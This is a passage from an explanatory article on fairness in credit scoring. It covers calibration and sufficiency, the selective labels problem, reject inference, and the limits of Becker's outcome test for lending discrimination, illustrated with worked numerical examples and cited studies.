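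Predictive parity also holds if everyone the lender accepts has the same score, as with the 0.95 cut-off. More generally, sufficiency holds if each score leads to a different decision. If a lender offered a different interest rate at each of the five levels in the example, applicants offered the same rate would all have the same level of risk, assuming that the rate does not itself affect repayment. Chouldechova makes the same point about a score with only two values, since accepting one value and rejecting the other keeps all the information in the score.

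If a score calibrated by group has only two values, those values must be the same in both groups for accepted applicants to repay at equal rates. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives an example in which the people with a positive prediction all score 40/42 in one group and 10/18 in the other, and everyone else scores zero. The scores are calibrated in each group, but the success rates among those with a positive prediction are 95% and 56%.

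When a score is calibrated by group, the repayment rate of each group's borrowers equals their average score, which must lie between the lowest and highest scores the lender accepts. The groups' repayment rates therefore cannot differ by more than the distance between those two scores, which is 20 points in the example. Most lenders use more than a single cut-off but don't make a separate decision for every score. If a lender offers one price to everyone who scores between 0.80 and 0.85, the groups' repayment rates at that price can differ by at most 5 points.

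### What ordinary training achieves

A lender doesn't know applicants' true probabilities of repayment and has to estimate them from past loans. It usually chooses the model with the smallest average error on that data, with no fairness requirement. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) shows that this tends to produce a score that is approximately calibrated by group.

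The calibration gap, E|S − P(Y = 1 | S, A)|, measures how far a score is from being calibrated by group. It is the average distance between a person's score and the actual repayment rate of people with the same score in the same group.

Training reduces this gap because correcting it lowers the model's error. This is easiest to see with squared error, the average of (S − Y)². In the miscalibrated example, group 2's applicants at 0.75 repay at 87.1%. Raising their score to 0.871 would cut their average squared error by 0.121², or about 0.015. A model whose error is already almost as low as possible cannot have many corrections of this size left to make.

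The argument leads to a bound in a few steps:

1. Let L be the squared error of the score, and L* the error of the best possible prediction from the applicant's characteristics and group together, P(Y = 1 | X, A).
2. Replace each person's score with the actual repayment rate for their score and group. The error falls by the average of (S − P(Y = 1 | S, A))².
3. The new error cannot be lower than L*, so that average is at most L − L*.
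4. An average distance cannot exceed the square root of the average squared distance, so the calibration gap is at most √(L − L*).

Liu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a broad class of error measures, including the logistic loss common in credit scoring. The bound is 4√((L − L*)/κ), where κ depends on the measure and is 1 for squared error. They prove the same bound for the sufficiency gap, which compares the repayment rate at each score in a person's group with the rate at that score across all groups combined.

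For a single group, their bound is 2√((L − L*)/(κ × P(A = a))), which is weaker for smaller groups. With squared error and L − L* = 0.0001, it allows a gap of 6.3 points in a group that makes up a tenth of applicants and 2.1 points in one that makes up nine-tenths.

L − L* can remain large if the lender has too little data, if its model is too simple, or if a person's group helps predict repayment but cannot be inferred from the inputs. Suppose two groups of equal size have identical characteristics on paper, but one repays at 90% and the other at 70%. However much data it has, a model that doesn't know the group can do no better than give everyone a score of 0.80, which is 10 points too low for the first group and 10 points too high for the second.

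Liu and colleagues therefore require that the model can roughly predict the group from the inputs. This condition is unnecessary if the group makes no difference to repayment once the lender knows the other characteristics. Leaving race or sex out of a model need not spoil calibration, because other inputs often contain much of the same information. Removing those inputs too, to try to make the model fairer, can worsen calibration.

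Liu and colleagues tested the theory on a standard dataset of 48,842 people, using logistic regression to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The scores were close to calibrated by race and by gender. Leaving group membership out of the model made calibration only slightly worse, and the groups' confidence intervals still overlapped in every tenth of the score range. The sufficiency gap shrank with more training examples and grew when the researchers removed features.

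This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce calibration, though it comes from predicting income rather than loan repayment. The theorem also assumes that the training data come from the population the model will score, which is doubtful when a lender trains only on past borrowers.

A score can be calibrated by group without being useful. Liu and colleagues point out that a score is perfectly calibrated if it gives everyone their group's average outcome. In the example with 2,000 applicants, everyone in group 1 would score 0.831 and everyone in group 2 would score 0.681. With a cut-off of 0.75, the lender would accept everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2. Canetti and colleagues use such a score to prove that a lender sometimes cannot equalise repayment rates, even with a different cut-off for each group, unless it rejects everyone in one group.

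The theorem does not guarantee sufficiency for decisions. The lender in the example has the best possible score, with L = L* and a calibration gap of zero, but repayment rates still differ by 5.4 points between the groups. Better training can shrink the rate part of a gap, but it does not remove the mix part. Benger and Ligett make the same point about scores that equal the true probabilities.

### Why published statements seem to conflict

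Researchers have made apparently contradictory claims about whether calibration by group implies sufficiency. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) report that Liu and colleagues and *Classification* state that ordinary training satisfies both, whereas Chouldechova writes that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity. Baumann and colleagues credit *Fairness Metrics* with clearing up the confusion.

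These claims are all correct, but they concern different variables. Calibration by group implies sufficiency of the *score*, Y ⊥ A | S, but not sufficiency of the *decision*, Y ⊥ A | D. *Classification* states the implication for scores and later warns that turning a score into a yes-or-no decision typically destroys calibration. When Baumann and colleagues conclude that calibration does not necessarily imply sufficiency, they mean sufficiency of the decision.

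The term "predictive parity" is also ambiguous. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) notes that it can apply to people with identical scores or to everyone on one side of a cut-off. A score calibrated by group always satisfies the first version but often not the second.

The confusion may come partly from the other two criteria, independence and separation. Benger and Ligett explain that if a score satisfies either one, decisions made with a single cut-off also satisfy it. Independence, for example, means that both groups have the same distribution of scores, so the same share of each group must be above any cut-off.

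Sufficiency is different because it concerns what the score predicts, and a cut-off discards most of that information. Someone who knows only that the lender in the example accepted an applicant should put the chance of repayment at 1,200/1,400, or 85.7%. Learning the applicant's group should change the estimate to 87.8% or 82.4%, because the group is evidence of how far above the cut-off the applicant scored. Someone who already knew the score would have no reason to change their estimate after learning the group.

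## What a lender can check when it sees only the loans it made

The example with 2,000 applicants includes numbers that no real lender has. It says that 76 of the 140 people rejected in group 1 would have repaid, and 236 of the 460 rejected in group 2. The lender's own records would show only this:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, repaid | 755 | 445 |
| Accepted, defaulted | 105 | 95 |
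| Rejected, outcome unknown | 140 | 460 |

A lender observes outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, since "label" is the machine-learning term for an outcome. For a rejected applicant, Y is counterfactual because the lender never made the loan.

Collecting more applications does not make up for the missing repayment outcomes of rejected applicants. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* that error rates calculated from accepted cases alone generally stay wrong however large the sample. In one of their experiments, an algorithm designed to equalise false positive rates between groups left them 0.7 percentage points apart on its incomplete training data, but 7.3 points apart on the test data.

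### The data each criterion needs

| Criterion | What the lender must know | Can its own records supply this? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Every applicant's group and decision | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Group and outcome of accepted applicants | Yes |
| Equal false omission rates | Group and outcome of rejected applicants | No |
| Separation | Group and outcome of all applicants | No |
| Calibration by group | Group, score and outcome at every score | Only at scores it accepts |

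A lender can compare acceptance rates across groups without knowing who repaid. For this reason, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) leave acceptance rates out of their analysis in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. The comparison does require a record of everyone who applied, which some datasets lack. The German credit dataset, a common test case in fairness research, covers only people who received a loan.

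Checking predictive parity requires the repayment outcomes of accepted applicants, which a lender has but an outsider may not. In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) could compare denial rates using federal records of mortgage applications. Those records include race but not repayment, so to compare default rates they had to match the records to files from the companies that collect the payments. They describe equal error rates as "generally infeasible" to compute, although they partly solved the problem using people who applied to several lenders.

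The lender can't calculate error rates because it doesn't know their denominators. For example, the share of good applicants accepted is the number of accepted applicants who repay divided by the number of all applicants who would repay, and the lender knows only the first number. Calculating the share among accepted applicants doesn't help because, as Valdrighi and colleagues point out, the gap between groups is then always zero. Everyone counted has been accepted, so the share is 755 out of 755 in group 1 and 445 out of 445 in group 2.

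A lender can check calibration only if it stored the scores it used, and only at the scores where it lends. In the example, these are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75. If group 2's applicants at 0.60 would repay at 78%, as in the earlier example of a miscalibrated score, the lender could not detect this from its records.

Predictive parity is therefore the only outcome-based criterion a lender can measure if it makes no loans below its cut-off, has no repayment data from elsewhere, and has no usable score. Scores are often missing when loan officers decide at their own discretion and record only the decision. An outside auditor also lacks them if the lender shares only decisions and repayments. If the lender has stored scores, it can also check calibration above the cut-off.

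Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, make the looser claim that sufficiency-based measures are "more widely applicable", because repayment is missing for declined applicants and separation is therefore hard to validate. This is right about the accepted half of sufficiency, but the rejected half needs the same missing outcomes as separation. Besides predictive parity, a lender can always compare acceptance rates. Only someone who had records of loans but not of applications would be limited to predictive parity.

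A lender can tell that its decisions fail sufficiency if repayment rates among accepted applicants differ between groups. If the rates are equal, it still can't confirm sufficiency, because its records are consistent with any false omission rate (the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid) from 0 to 100%.

### How much the missing outcomes could matter

The lender cannot calculate the share of good applicants it accepts, but it can calculate the lowest and highest possible values. The share is 100% if none of the rejected applicants would have repaid. It is lowest if all of them would have repaid, and then equals the number of repaid loans divided by the total of repaid loans and rejections. The lowest possible share is 755/(755 + 140) = 84.4% in group 1 and 445/(445 + 460) = 49.2% in group 2.

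| | Group 1: possible range | Group 1: true value | Group 2: possible range | Group 2: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good applicants accepted | 84.4–100% | 90.9% | 49.2–100% | 65.3% |
| Would-be defaulters accepted | 42.9–100% | 62.1% | 17.1–100% | 29.8% |
| False omission rate | 0–100% | 54.3% | 0–100% | 51.3% |
| Base rate | 75.5–89.5% | 83.1% | 44.5–90.5% | 68.1% |

The true values come from the invented example, and the lender cannot see them. Its records are consistent with good applicants in group 1 being anywhere from 51 percentage points more likely to get a loan than those in group 2 to 16 points less likely. The lender also cannot tell which group has the higher base rate.

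The ranges are wider for group 2 because the lender rejects more of its applicants. Lenders that reject most applicants learn very little from this calculation. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reports that the online lender LendingClub received 1,839,397 applications in 2014 and funded 223,102, of which 41,161 defaulted. By the same calculation, LendingClub accepted between 10% and 100% of its good applicants.

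A lender can still sometimes rule out separation from records like these. Per 1,000 applicants, group 1 has more people who repaid a loan (755 against 445) and slightly more who defaulted on one (105 against 95). If both error rates were equal across the groups, group 1 would need a larger share of applicants who would repay *and* a larger share who would default. That is impossible, because the two shares add up to 100% in each group. Sampling error aside, at least one error rate must differ, but the lender cannot tell which.

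### Lending to a random few below the cut-off

The most direct remedy is for the lender to accept a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and see whether they repay. This requires no assumption about how rejected applicants differ from accepted ones.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random, which lenders rarely do. Of the loans approved at random, 66% went bad, meaning the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Of the 39,579 loans that Monedo approved in the normal way, 39% went bad.

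The 66% covers applicants of every kind, so the bad rate among those Monedo would have rejected must be higher. How much higher is unclear, because the published figures are inconsistent. The data contain 18,047 rejected applications, which implies that Monedo accepted 69% of applicants. At that rate, even if every loan to a rejected applicant had gone bad, the bad rate among all applicants would be at most 58%, below the 66% observed. Either the data leave out many rejections or the random loans went to a different mix of applicants. Elsewhere the paper gives Monedo's past acceptance rates as 20% to 40%, which would put the bad rate among rejected applicants between 73% and 84%.

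Random lending is expensive. Suppose the lender in the example accepts a tenth of the people below its cut-off at random, 14 in group 1 and 46 in group 2. It should expect to lose about 55 on these loans, or 9% of its expected profit of 600. Nearly half of these borrowers would default, which would harm them too.

In return, the lender could narrow the share of good applicants accepted to roughly 87–95% in group 1 and 60–72% in group 2, enough to show that the groups differ. It would still know little about whether sufficiency holds among rejected applicants. With so few loans, the estimated difference between the two groups' false omission rates would have a standard error of about 15 points, while the true difference is 3 points. Even lending to all 600 would leave a standard error of about 5 points.

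When some loan officers are more lenient than others, they approve applicants whom stricter officers would reject. The lender can then see whether those applicants repay without running an experiment, and researchers have developed tests that use these differences between officers.

### Reject inference

Credit modellers have long estimated the missing outcomes, a practice they call reject inference. The simplest method is to count every rejected applicant as a default. Another is to train a model on accepted applicants and use it to label the rejected ones. In a third, called parcelling, the analyst sorts rejected applicants into score bands and assumes that they default more often than accepted applicants in the same band, by a margin the analyst chooses.

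Many of these methods assume that outcomes are "missing at random": among people with the same recorded characteristics X, rejected applicants would repay at the same rate as accepted ones. In symbols,

P(Y = 1 | D = 0, X) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, X).

Goel and colleagues show that this is reasonable when software makes every decision using only recorded characteristics. It fails when a person also considers something that affects repayment but is not in the data. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who turn down applicants with a court judgment against them, whatever their score. If the data do not include court judgments, an accepted applicant is a better risk than a rejected one who looks identical in the data.

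A lender that never lends below a score of 0.75 has no accepted applicants at 0.60 to compare with the rejected ones, even if its decisions are fully automated. Its model must extrapolate from people with higher scores. LendingClub had such a floor. In Bücker's data, the lowest credit score with a funded loan was 662, and 66% of declined applications were below it.

Errors in the estimates carry over into the fairness measures and can distort the comparison between groups even when the model is equally wrong about both. Valdrighi and colleagues show that when a lender estimates base rates this way, the error in each group's rate is the group's rejection rate multiplied by the average error among its rejected applicants. Suppose the lender's model overstates repayment by 10 points for rejected applicants in both groups. This adds 0.14 × 10 = 1.4 points to group 1's base rate and 0.46 × 10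 = 4.6 points to group 2's, so the gap in base rates appears to be 11.8 points instead of 15. The gap in the share of good applicants accepted appears to be 28.1 points instead of 25.5.

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, warn that testing a model on accepted applicants alone can be highly misleading, especially when measuring fairness. The danger is greatest when a lender plans to lower its cut-off or adopt a new score, because either change would admit people like those it used to reject. Past loans can still show what would happen under a higher cut-off. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a test on past borrowers predicted that 1.4% of the people accepted by a new scorecard would default, but in a representative sample 21% did.

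Their own reject inference method recovered about a quarter of the accuracy that the simulated scorecard lost because of missing outcomes. After also testing several methods on Monedo's random loans, they conclude that reject inference has only modest potential to improve scorecards.

Some methods avoid assuming that outcomes are missing at random by using a "shadow variable", a characteristic that predicts repayment but has no effect on acceptance once repayment and the other characteristics are known. Comparing accepted applicants with different values of this variable gives information about the rejected ones.

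Bücker re-examined a 2013 study of this type that he had co-authored. A German bank had received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The study used months at the current address as its shadow variable because this seemed to have no effect on acceptance. But it also hardly predicted repayment, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a conventional minimum of 10. The study had estimated that the odds of acceptance were about 939 times higher for a good risk than for a bad one. Bücker found that the data were compatible with anything from about 1.6 to about 630,000 times.

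A shadow variable must predict repayment without affecting acceptance. None of the 13 characteristics in the German data met both requirements, nor did any of the six Bücker tested at LendingClub. He also proves that this is what to expect from a bank that builds the best possible scorecard. Such a bank uses every characteristic that helps predict repayment, so all of those characteristics affect acceptance. A shadow variable would therefore have to be a predictor of repayment that the lender did not use.

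### Repayment of other loans

A rejected applicant often has debts to other lenders. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used TransUnion credit bureau records to follow rejected mortgage applicants for 24 months. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan. They could observe this outcome for nearly all the rejected applicants.

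The method assumes that someone who falls behind on a credit card would also have fallen behind on the mortgage. Blattner and Nelson found that the two kinds of default were highly correlated, but they could check this only among people who got a mortgage. A rejected applicant who manages a small card balance might not have managed a large mortgage payment. Comparing groups also requires the link between the two kinds of default to be equally strong in each group. If members of one group tend to protect their home by letting card payments slip, the method will overstate their mortgage defaults.

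The credit bureau did not record rejections either. Blattner and Nelson inferred a rejection whenever a mortgage lender had checked a person's credit and no new mortgage appeared in the next three quarters. Some of these people may have been approved and then changed their minds.

### Narrower ranges from weaker assumptions

A researcher can state a range of plausible repayment rates for rejected applicants instead of estimating one outcome for each. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) set limits on how much the default rate can differ between accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded characteristics. They then calculate the range of error rates, or other measures, that these limits allow. The researcher can use default on other loans to set the limits, without treating it as a perfect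 substitute for the missing outcome.

In the example, suppose the lender assumes that between 40% and 75% of the people it rejected in each group would have repaid. The share of good applicants accepted is then 87.8–93.1% in group 1 and 56.3–70.7% in group 2. The ranges no longer overlap, so the lender can conclude that good applicants in group 2 are less likely to get a loan, provided the assumption holds.

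A lender can also calculate how extreme the missing outcomes would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues call this the breakdown level. They calculated it for a large Australian bank's credit score, which appeared to be more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. In the example, the lender accepts the same share of good applicants from each group only if group 2's rejected applicants would have repaid at 18% of the rate of group 1's. If half of group 1's rejected applicants would have repaid, the figure for group 2 would have to be 9%. The lender can't rule this out from its records, but it would have little reason to believe it.

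Small departures from missing at random can matter a lot in real data. Bücker took nine scorecard coefficients that were statistically significant among the German bank's accepted existing customers. He then allowed good applicants to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad ones with the same recorded characteristics. Only one of the nine, the coefficient for the lowest class of credit bureau rating, still had a clear sign.

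Some conclusions need no assumption about the missing outcomes. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show how to test whether another rule would make fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap in acceptance rates. They assume that the existing rule predicted every missing outcome correctly, which is the case most favourable to it. If another rule still makes fewer errors, it would do so whatever the true outcomes are.

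The theorem requires that, for every combination of recorded characteristics, some borrowers repaid and others defaulted. It is therefore better suited to lenders whose staff sometimes accept weak applicants than to lenders with a strict cut-off. It also treats lending to someone who defaults and rejecting someone who would have repaid as equally serious errors, although the default usually costs the lender more.

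### Problems in measuring repayment among accepted applicants

Predictive parity avoids the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, but measuring it is not always straightforward.

A lender can't observe repayment by applicants who turn down its offer. If one in ten accepted applicants declines, the repayment rate among all those accepted could fall anywhere within a 10-percentage-point range, nearly twice the gap in the example. Applicants who decline may be better risks than those who borrow, since lower-risk applicants are more likely to have other offers. An auditor can compare repayment among borrowers instead, but the result then depends partly on which applicants chose to take the loan.

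**Inferred group membership.** When a lender has no record of its applicants' race, auditors often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group 2, odds of 3 to 7. If one of them lives in a neighbourhood where group 2 members are four times as likely to live as group 1 members, the odds that this person belongs to group 2 rise to 12 to 7, a probability of 63%. Blattner and Nelson use a version of this method and assign each person to the most likely group, which in this example would be wrong for 37% of people with that surname in that neighbourhood.

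The race estimates reportedly correlate highly with the race that borrowers stated on mortgage forms, and combining name and address works better than using either alone. But the remaining errors affect the comparison, and if they are unrelated to repayment, they shrink the measured gap between the groups' repayment rates. Suppose 10% of the borrowers labelled group 1 belong to group 2, and 20% of those labelled group 2 belong to group 1. The measured gap is then the true gap multiplied by 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so a true gap of 5.4 percentage points would be measured as 3.8.

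BISG's errors may well be related to repayment, because neighbourhoods differ in income as well as race. Suppose BISG misclassifies 100 of group 2's 540 borrowers as group 1 because they live in richer areas, and 95 of them repay. The measured repayment rates are then 850/960 = 88.5% and 350/440 = 79.5%, a gap of 9 points. An auditor therefore can't assume that these errors make the measured gap too small.

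Recent loans can distort the comparison, because a borrower who has not defaulted yet may still do so. Suppose that in both groups 6% of borrowers default within one year and 12% within two. If 20% of group 1's loans and 60% of group 2's are one year old and the rest are two years old, the default rates so far are 10.8% for group 1 and 8.4% for group 2. Group 2 looks safer only because more of its loans are new. This can easily happen when a lender has recently expanded its lending to one group.

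A lender can correct this by following every loan for the same length of time and leaving out those too recent to have been followed that long. Elzayn and colleagues had repayment records up to 2023 and counted defaults over two years, so they included only mortgages applied for by 2021. This method makes the results always out of date by at least the length of the period.

**Sampling error.** Repayment rates would vary somewhat from one set of borrowers to the next even if the lender's rule and its applicants stayed the same. For a gap between two groups, the standard error is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n for each group, where p is the repayment rate and n the number of loans. In the example this is

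√(0.878 × 0.122/860 + 0.824 × 0.176/540) = 0.020,

or about 2 points. The measured gap of 5.4 points therefore has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 9.3 points. That is good evidence of a difference, but a poor guide to its size. A lender with a tenth as many loans would have an interval from −7 to 18 points and could not tell which group repaid at the higher rate. To measure the gap to within a point either way, the lender would need about 15 times as many loans as in the example, or 21,000.

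Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) argue in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* for formal statistical tests of this kind instead of rules of thumb. The best-known rule of thumb comes from US employment guidelines, which treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's. A four-fifths rule for repayment rates would pass the lender in the example, since 82.4% is 94% of 87.8%. The rule ignores sample size, so the result would be the same for 50 loans as for 50 million.

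A test, by contrast, will detect a gap too small to matter if there are enough loans and miss a large one if there are too few. The formula also treats defaults as independent, although a recession or the closure of a large employer can cause many at once. The interval for one year's loans therefore understates how much the gap might differ in another year.

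## Whether unequal repayment rates reveal a double standard

A lender applies a double standard if it requires a higher probability of repayment from one group than from another. Outsiders can rarely observe these required probabilities, or cut-offs, but they can sometimes observe repayment. The economist Gary Becker argued that the group whose borrowers repay more often faces the higher cut-off, an inference researchers call the outcome test. Becker set out the theory behind it in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), and Richard Peterson applied it to bank loans in 1981.

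### Becker's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A prejudiced lender wants to make money but dislikes lending to one group, so it requires a higher expected profit from members of that group than from other people.
2. Profit depends on repayment, so the lender sets a higher cut-off for that group.
3. The riskiest borrowers it accepts from that group are therefore safer than the riskiest it accepts from other groups.
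4. The group's borrowers therefore repay more often on average.

Suppose the lender in the example with 2,000 applicants dislikes group 2 and raises that group's cut-off to 0.85, while keeping group 1's at 0.75. The lender then expects to earn 0.40 on each of its riskiest borrowers from group 2 and nothing on its riskiest from group 1. It requires that extra 0.40 before it will lend to a member of group 2.

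Becker applied the argument to mortgages in a 1993 column for *Business Week*. He wrote that default rates on loans that discriminatory banks make to Black and Hispanic borrowers "should be lower, not higher, than those on mortgage loans to whites". *Consider default rates when assessing claims of disparate impact*, a policy article from the US think tank R Street, still relies on this sentence.

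The outcome test is attractive because studies of refusals are hard to do well. To show that a lender refuses people because of their race, a researcher has to account for everything else the lender considered. If the data leave out credit history, a lender that refuses people with poor credit may appear to refuse them because of their race. The outcome test seems to avoid this problem because the analyst needs to know only who repaid and which group they belong to.

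### The average borrower and the borrower at the cut-off

The main objection is to the last step, from the riskiest borrowers to the average, because average repayment rates can differ even when both groups face the same cut-off. With a single cut-off of 0.75, group 1's borrowers repay at 87.8% and group 2's at 82.4%, because more of group 1's borrowers are well above the cut-off. An analyst who followed Becker would wrongly conclude that the lender demands more of group 1.

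Economists call borrowers above the cut-off inframarginal, because they would still get loans if the cut-off were slightly higher. These borrowers affect the average repayment rate but provide no information about where the cut-off is, which is known as the problem of inframarginality.

This also happens in practice. In *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. The outcome test in this setting compares how often searches succeed, and they found that inframarginality can make it misleading.

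The test can also miss a double standard. If the lender uses a cut-off of 0.85 for group 2 only, it accepts 300 people from that group, of whom 265 (88.3%) repay, compared with 87.8% in group 1. The difference of half a percentage point has a standard error of about 2 points, so the lender's records would show no clear gap. Yet the lender has refused 240 applicants from group 2 who have a 75% chance of repaying, while accepting all 160 applicants from group 1 with the same chance. Repayment rates can therefore be nearly equal when decisions are biased, even though, as Hertweck and Heitz write, equal rates among accepted men and women might be seen as proof that the decisions contain no systematic bias.

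The double standard would not show up in the lender's profits either, since applicants at 0.75 only break even.

A milder double standard can make the test misidentify which group the lender treats more harshly. If the lender refuses half of group 2's applicants at 0.75, it accepts 420 people from that group and 355 of them repay, or 84.5%. Group 1 still repays at the higher rate, so the analyst would conclude that the lender is harder on group 1, when it is actually harder on group 2.

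Galster (1996) constructs a similar case in *Comparing Loan Performance Between Races as a Test for Discrimination*. Lenders give ordinary mortgages to the strongest applicants and government-insured ones to applicants in the middle. Under equal standards, the average creditworthiness score among borrowers with insured loans is 32 for the minority and 47 for the majority. Prejudiced lenders then raise both cut-offs for the minority by 5 points. They reject a minority applicant with a score of 22 and move one with a score of 61 from an ordinary mortgage to an insured one. This raises the minority's average among insured borrowers to 45, still below the majority's 47.

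Becker was right that a higher cut-off makes a group's borrowers safer. In the example, group 2's repayment rate rises from 82.4% to 84.5% and then to 88.3% as the lender raises the group's cut-off. But to detect this rise, an analyst has to know what group 2's rate would have been under the same cut-off as group 1. That rate depends on the mix of applicants, and it would equal group 1's only if the two groups had the same average risk above a common cut-off.

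An analyst who knows that one group's applicants are riskier can sometimes infer a double standard from equal repayment rates. Quigley (1996), in *Mortgage Performance and Housing Market Discrimination*, argues that if group B's distribution of creditworthiness is shifted below group W's, a common cut-off would give B a lower repayment rate. If B instead repays at the same rate as W or a higher one, lenders must have held B to a higher standard. By this reasoning, the nearly equal rates of 88.3% and 87.8% in the example are evidence for a double standard.

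Quigley bases this on stochastic dominance, which means that at every score, W has at least as large a share of its applicants at or above that score as B does. That is not quite enough. Take 100 applicants from each group:

| Probability of repaying | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 40 | 90 |

W dominates B, but with a cut-off of 0.75 for both, B's borrowers repay at 95% and W's at 78.3%. The conclusion requires the stronger condition that the number of W applicants per B applicant never falls as the score rises. The example with 2,000 applicants satisfies this condition, since group 1 has 0.2 applicants per group 2 applicant at the lowest score and 4 at the highest. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) build a combined test on this condition and find that the condition holds approximately in data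 from an online lender and elsewhere. However, they had to estimate the risk of applicants whose repayment nobody observed.

### Discrimination without a higher cut-off

Becker's argument also requires prejudice to take the form of a higher cut-off. A lender can set one accurately only if it knows what predicts default. Browne and Tootell, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, wrote in 1995 that most mortgage lenders had not been tracking these predictors because mortgages seemed safe.

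Prejudice may also be unrelated to risk. Browne and Tootell mention loan officers who dislike Black and Hispanic applicants, or who misread a style of speech or a lack of eye contact. Such officers might turn down strong and weak applicants alike. If the lender in the example refused one in ten of the group 2 applicants it would otherwise accept at each score, 54 people would lose their loans, but group 2's repayment rate would still be 82.4%.

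Lenders can also refuse loans in particular neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Tootell, in *Defaults, Denials, and Discrimination in Mortgage Lending* (1993), points out that if minority and white applicants are equally profitable, redlining minority areas can leave default rates the same for accepted applicants in both groups. Applicants in the redlined areas whose loans would have been profitable are refused, so they never appear in the default data.

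**Applicants who borrow elsewhere.** Galster notes that the argument assumes qualified people turned down by a prejudiced lender cannot get a mortgage from another one. If a second lender accepts the 240 applicants whom the first refused, group 2's borrowers across the market repay at 82.4% again. This matters for studies that pool many lenders. Elizabeth Julian, then the acting head of fair housing at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), reported that approval by another lender often makes applicants suspect discrimination by the first (Julian, in *HUD's Policy Commentary*).

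A lender may use race as a clue to risks it cannot observe, which is called statistical discrimination. Suppose that applicants from group 2 repay less often than applicants from group 1 with the same income, savings and credit record. A lender interested only in profit might then require better records from group 2, so that the riskiest borrowers it accepts from each group have the same chance of repaying. This lender gives up no profit out of prejudice, so even a perfect comparison of repayment rates at the cut-off would find no difference. But US law forbids judging an applicant by the average of a racial group. An outcome test can therefore detect, at best, discrimination that goes beyond what profit would explain.

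### Terms, collection and the cost of a default

Repayment also depends on the terms of the loan and how the lender treats its borrowers. Suppose the lender in the example sets group 2's cut-off at 0.85 and also charges group 2 a higher interest rate, which cuts each borrower's chance of repaying by 6 percentage points. Group 2's repayment rate falls from 88.3% to 82.3%. The lender's repayment rates now look almost the same as if it used one cut-off and one interest rate for both groups, even though it treats group 2 worse in both respects.

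Tootell assumes in his model that all borrowers pay the same mortgage rate, and cites evidence that rates did not differ between racial groups. He adds that lenders could still change the terms by requiring a larger down payment. Assuming a single price was more reasonable for mortgages at that time than for online lenders that set a price for each applicant.

How lenders collect debts also affects repayment rates. Hertweck and Heitz describe bank clerks who give men more time than women to make a late payment. The men then have better repayment records than they would have had under the same deadlines as the women. In *Why Default Rates Cannot Shed Light on Mortgage Discrimination* (1996), Yinger observes that studies of mortgage "default" usually count foreclosures, in which the lender takes the house. Lenders have a lot of freedom over when to foreclose. If they offer white borrowers new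 payment schedules but foreclose quickly on minority borrowers, their own decisions create a difference in recorded defaults. Yinger had only anecdotal evidence that lenders did this.

Finally, what a lender cares about is profit, and the default rate measures it imperfectly. In Tootell's model a lender can earn a safe return r₀ elsewhere or make a mortgage at interest rate r. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses a share L of the loan. With P for the probability of default, the mortgage is worth making when

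r(1 − P) − L × P > r₀, which is the same as P < (r − r₀) / (r + L).

With a mortgage rate of 8%, a safe return of 6% and a loss of 20% of the loan on default, the highest acceptable probability of default is 0.02/0.28, or 7.1%. If the lender loses only 10% of the loan, the limit is 0.02/0.18, or 11.1%.

Suppose that defaults cost 20% of the loan in one group and 10% in the other, perhaps because the second group's houses are easier to resell. A lender that accepts default probabilities up to 7.1% in the first group and 9% in the second is requiring more profit from the second, about 6.4% at the cut-off compared with 6%, even though the second group's riskiest accepted borrowers default more often. Yinger notes that Becker claims in his column both that a discriminating bank's minority loans "would be more profitable than loans to whites" and that they would default less. The claim about profit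 follows more directly from Becker's theory.

### The mortgage dispute of the 1990s

Federal data published in October 1991 showed that US lenders turned down Black and Hispanic mortgage applicants two to three times as often as white ones. The data did not include credit history or the size of the down payment, and lenders said these explained the difference.

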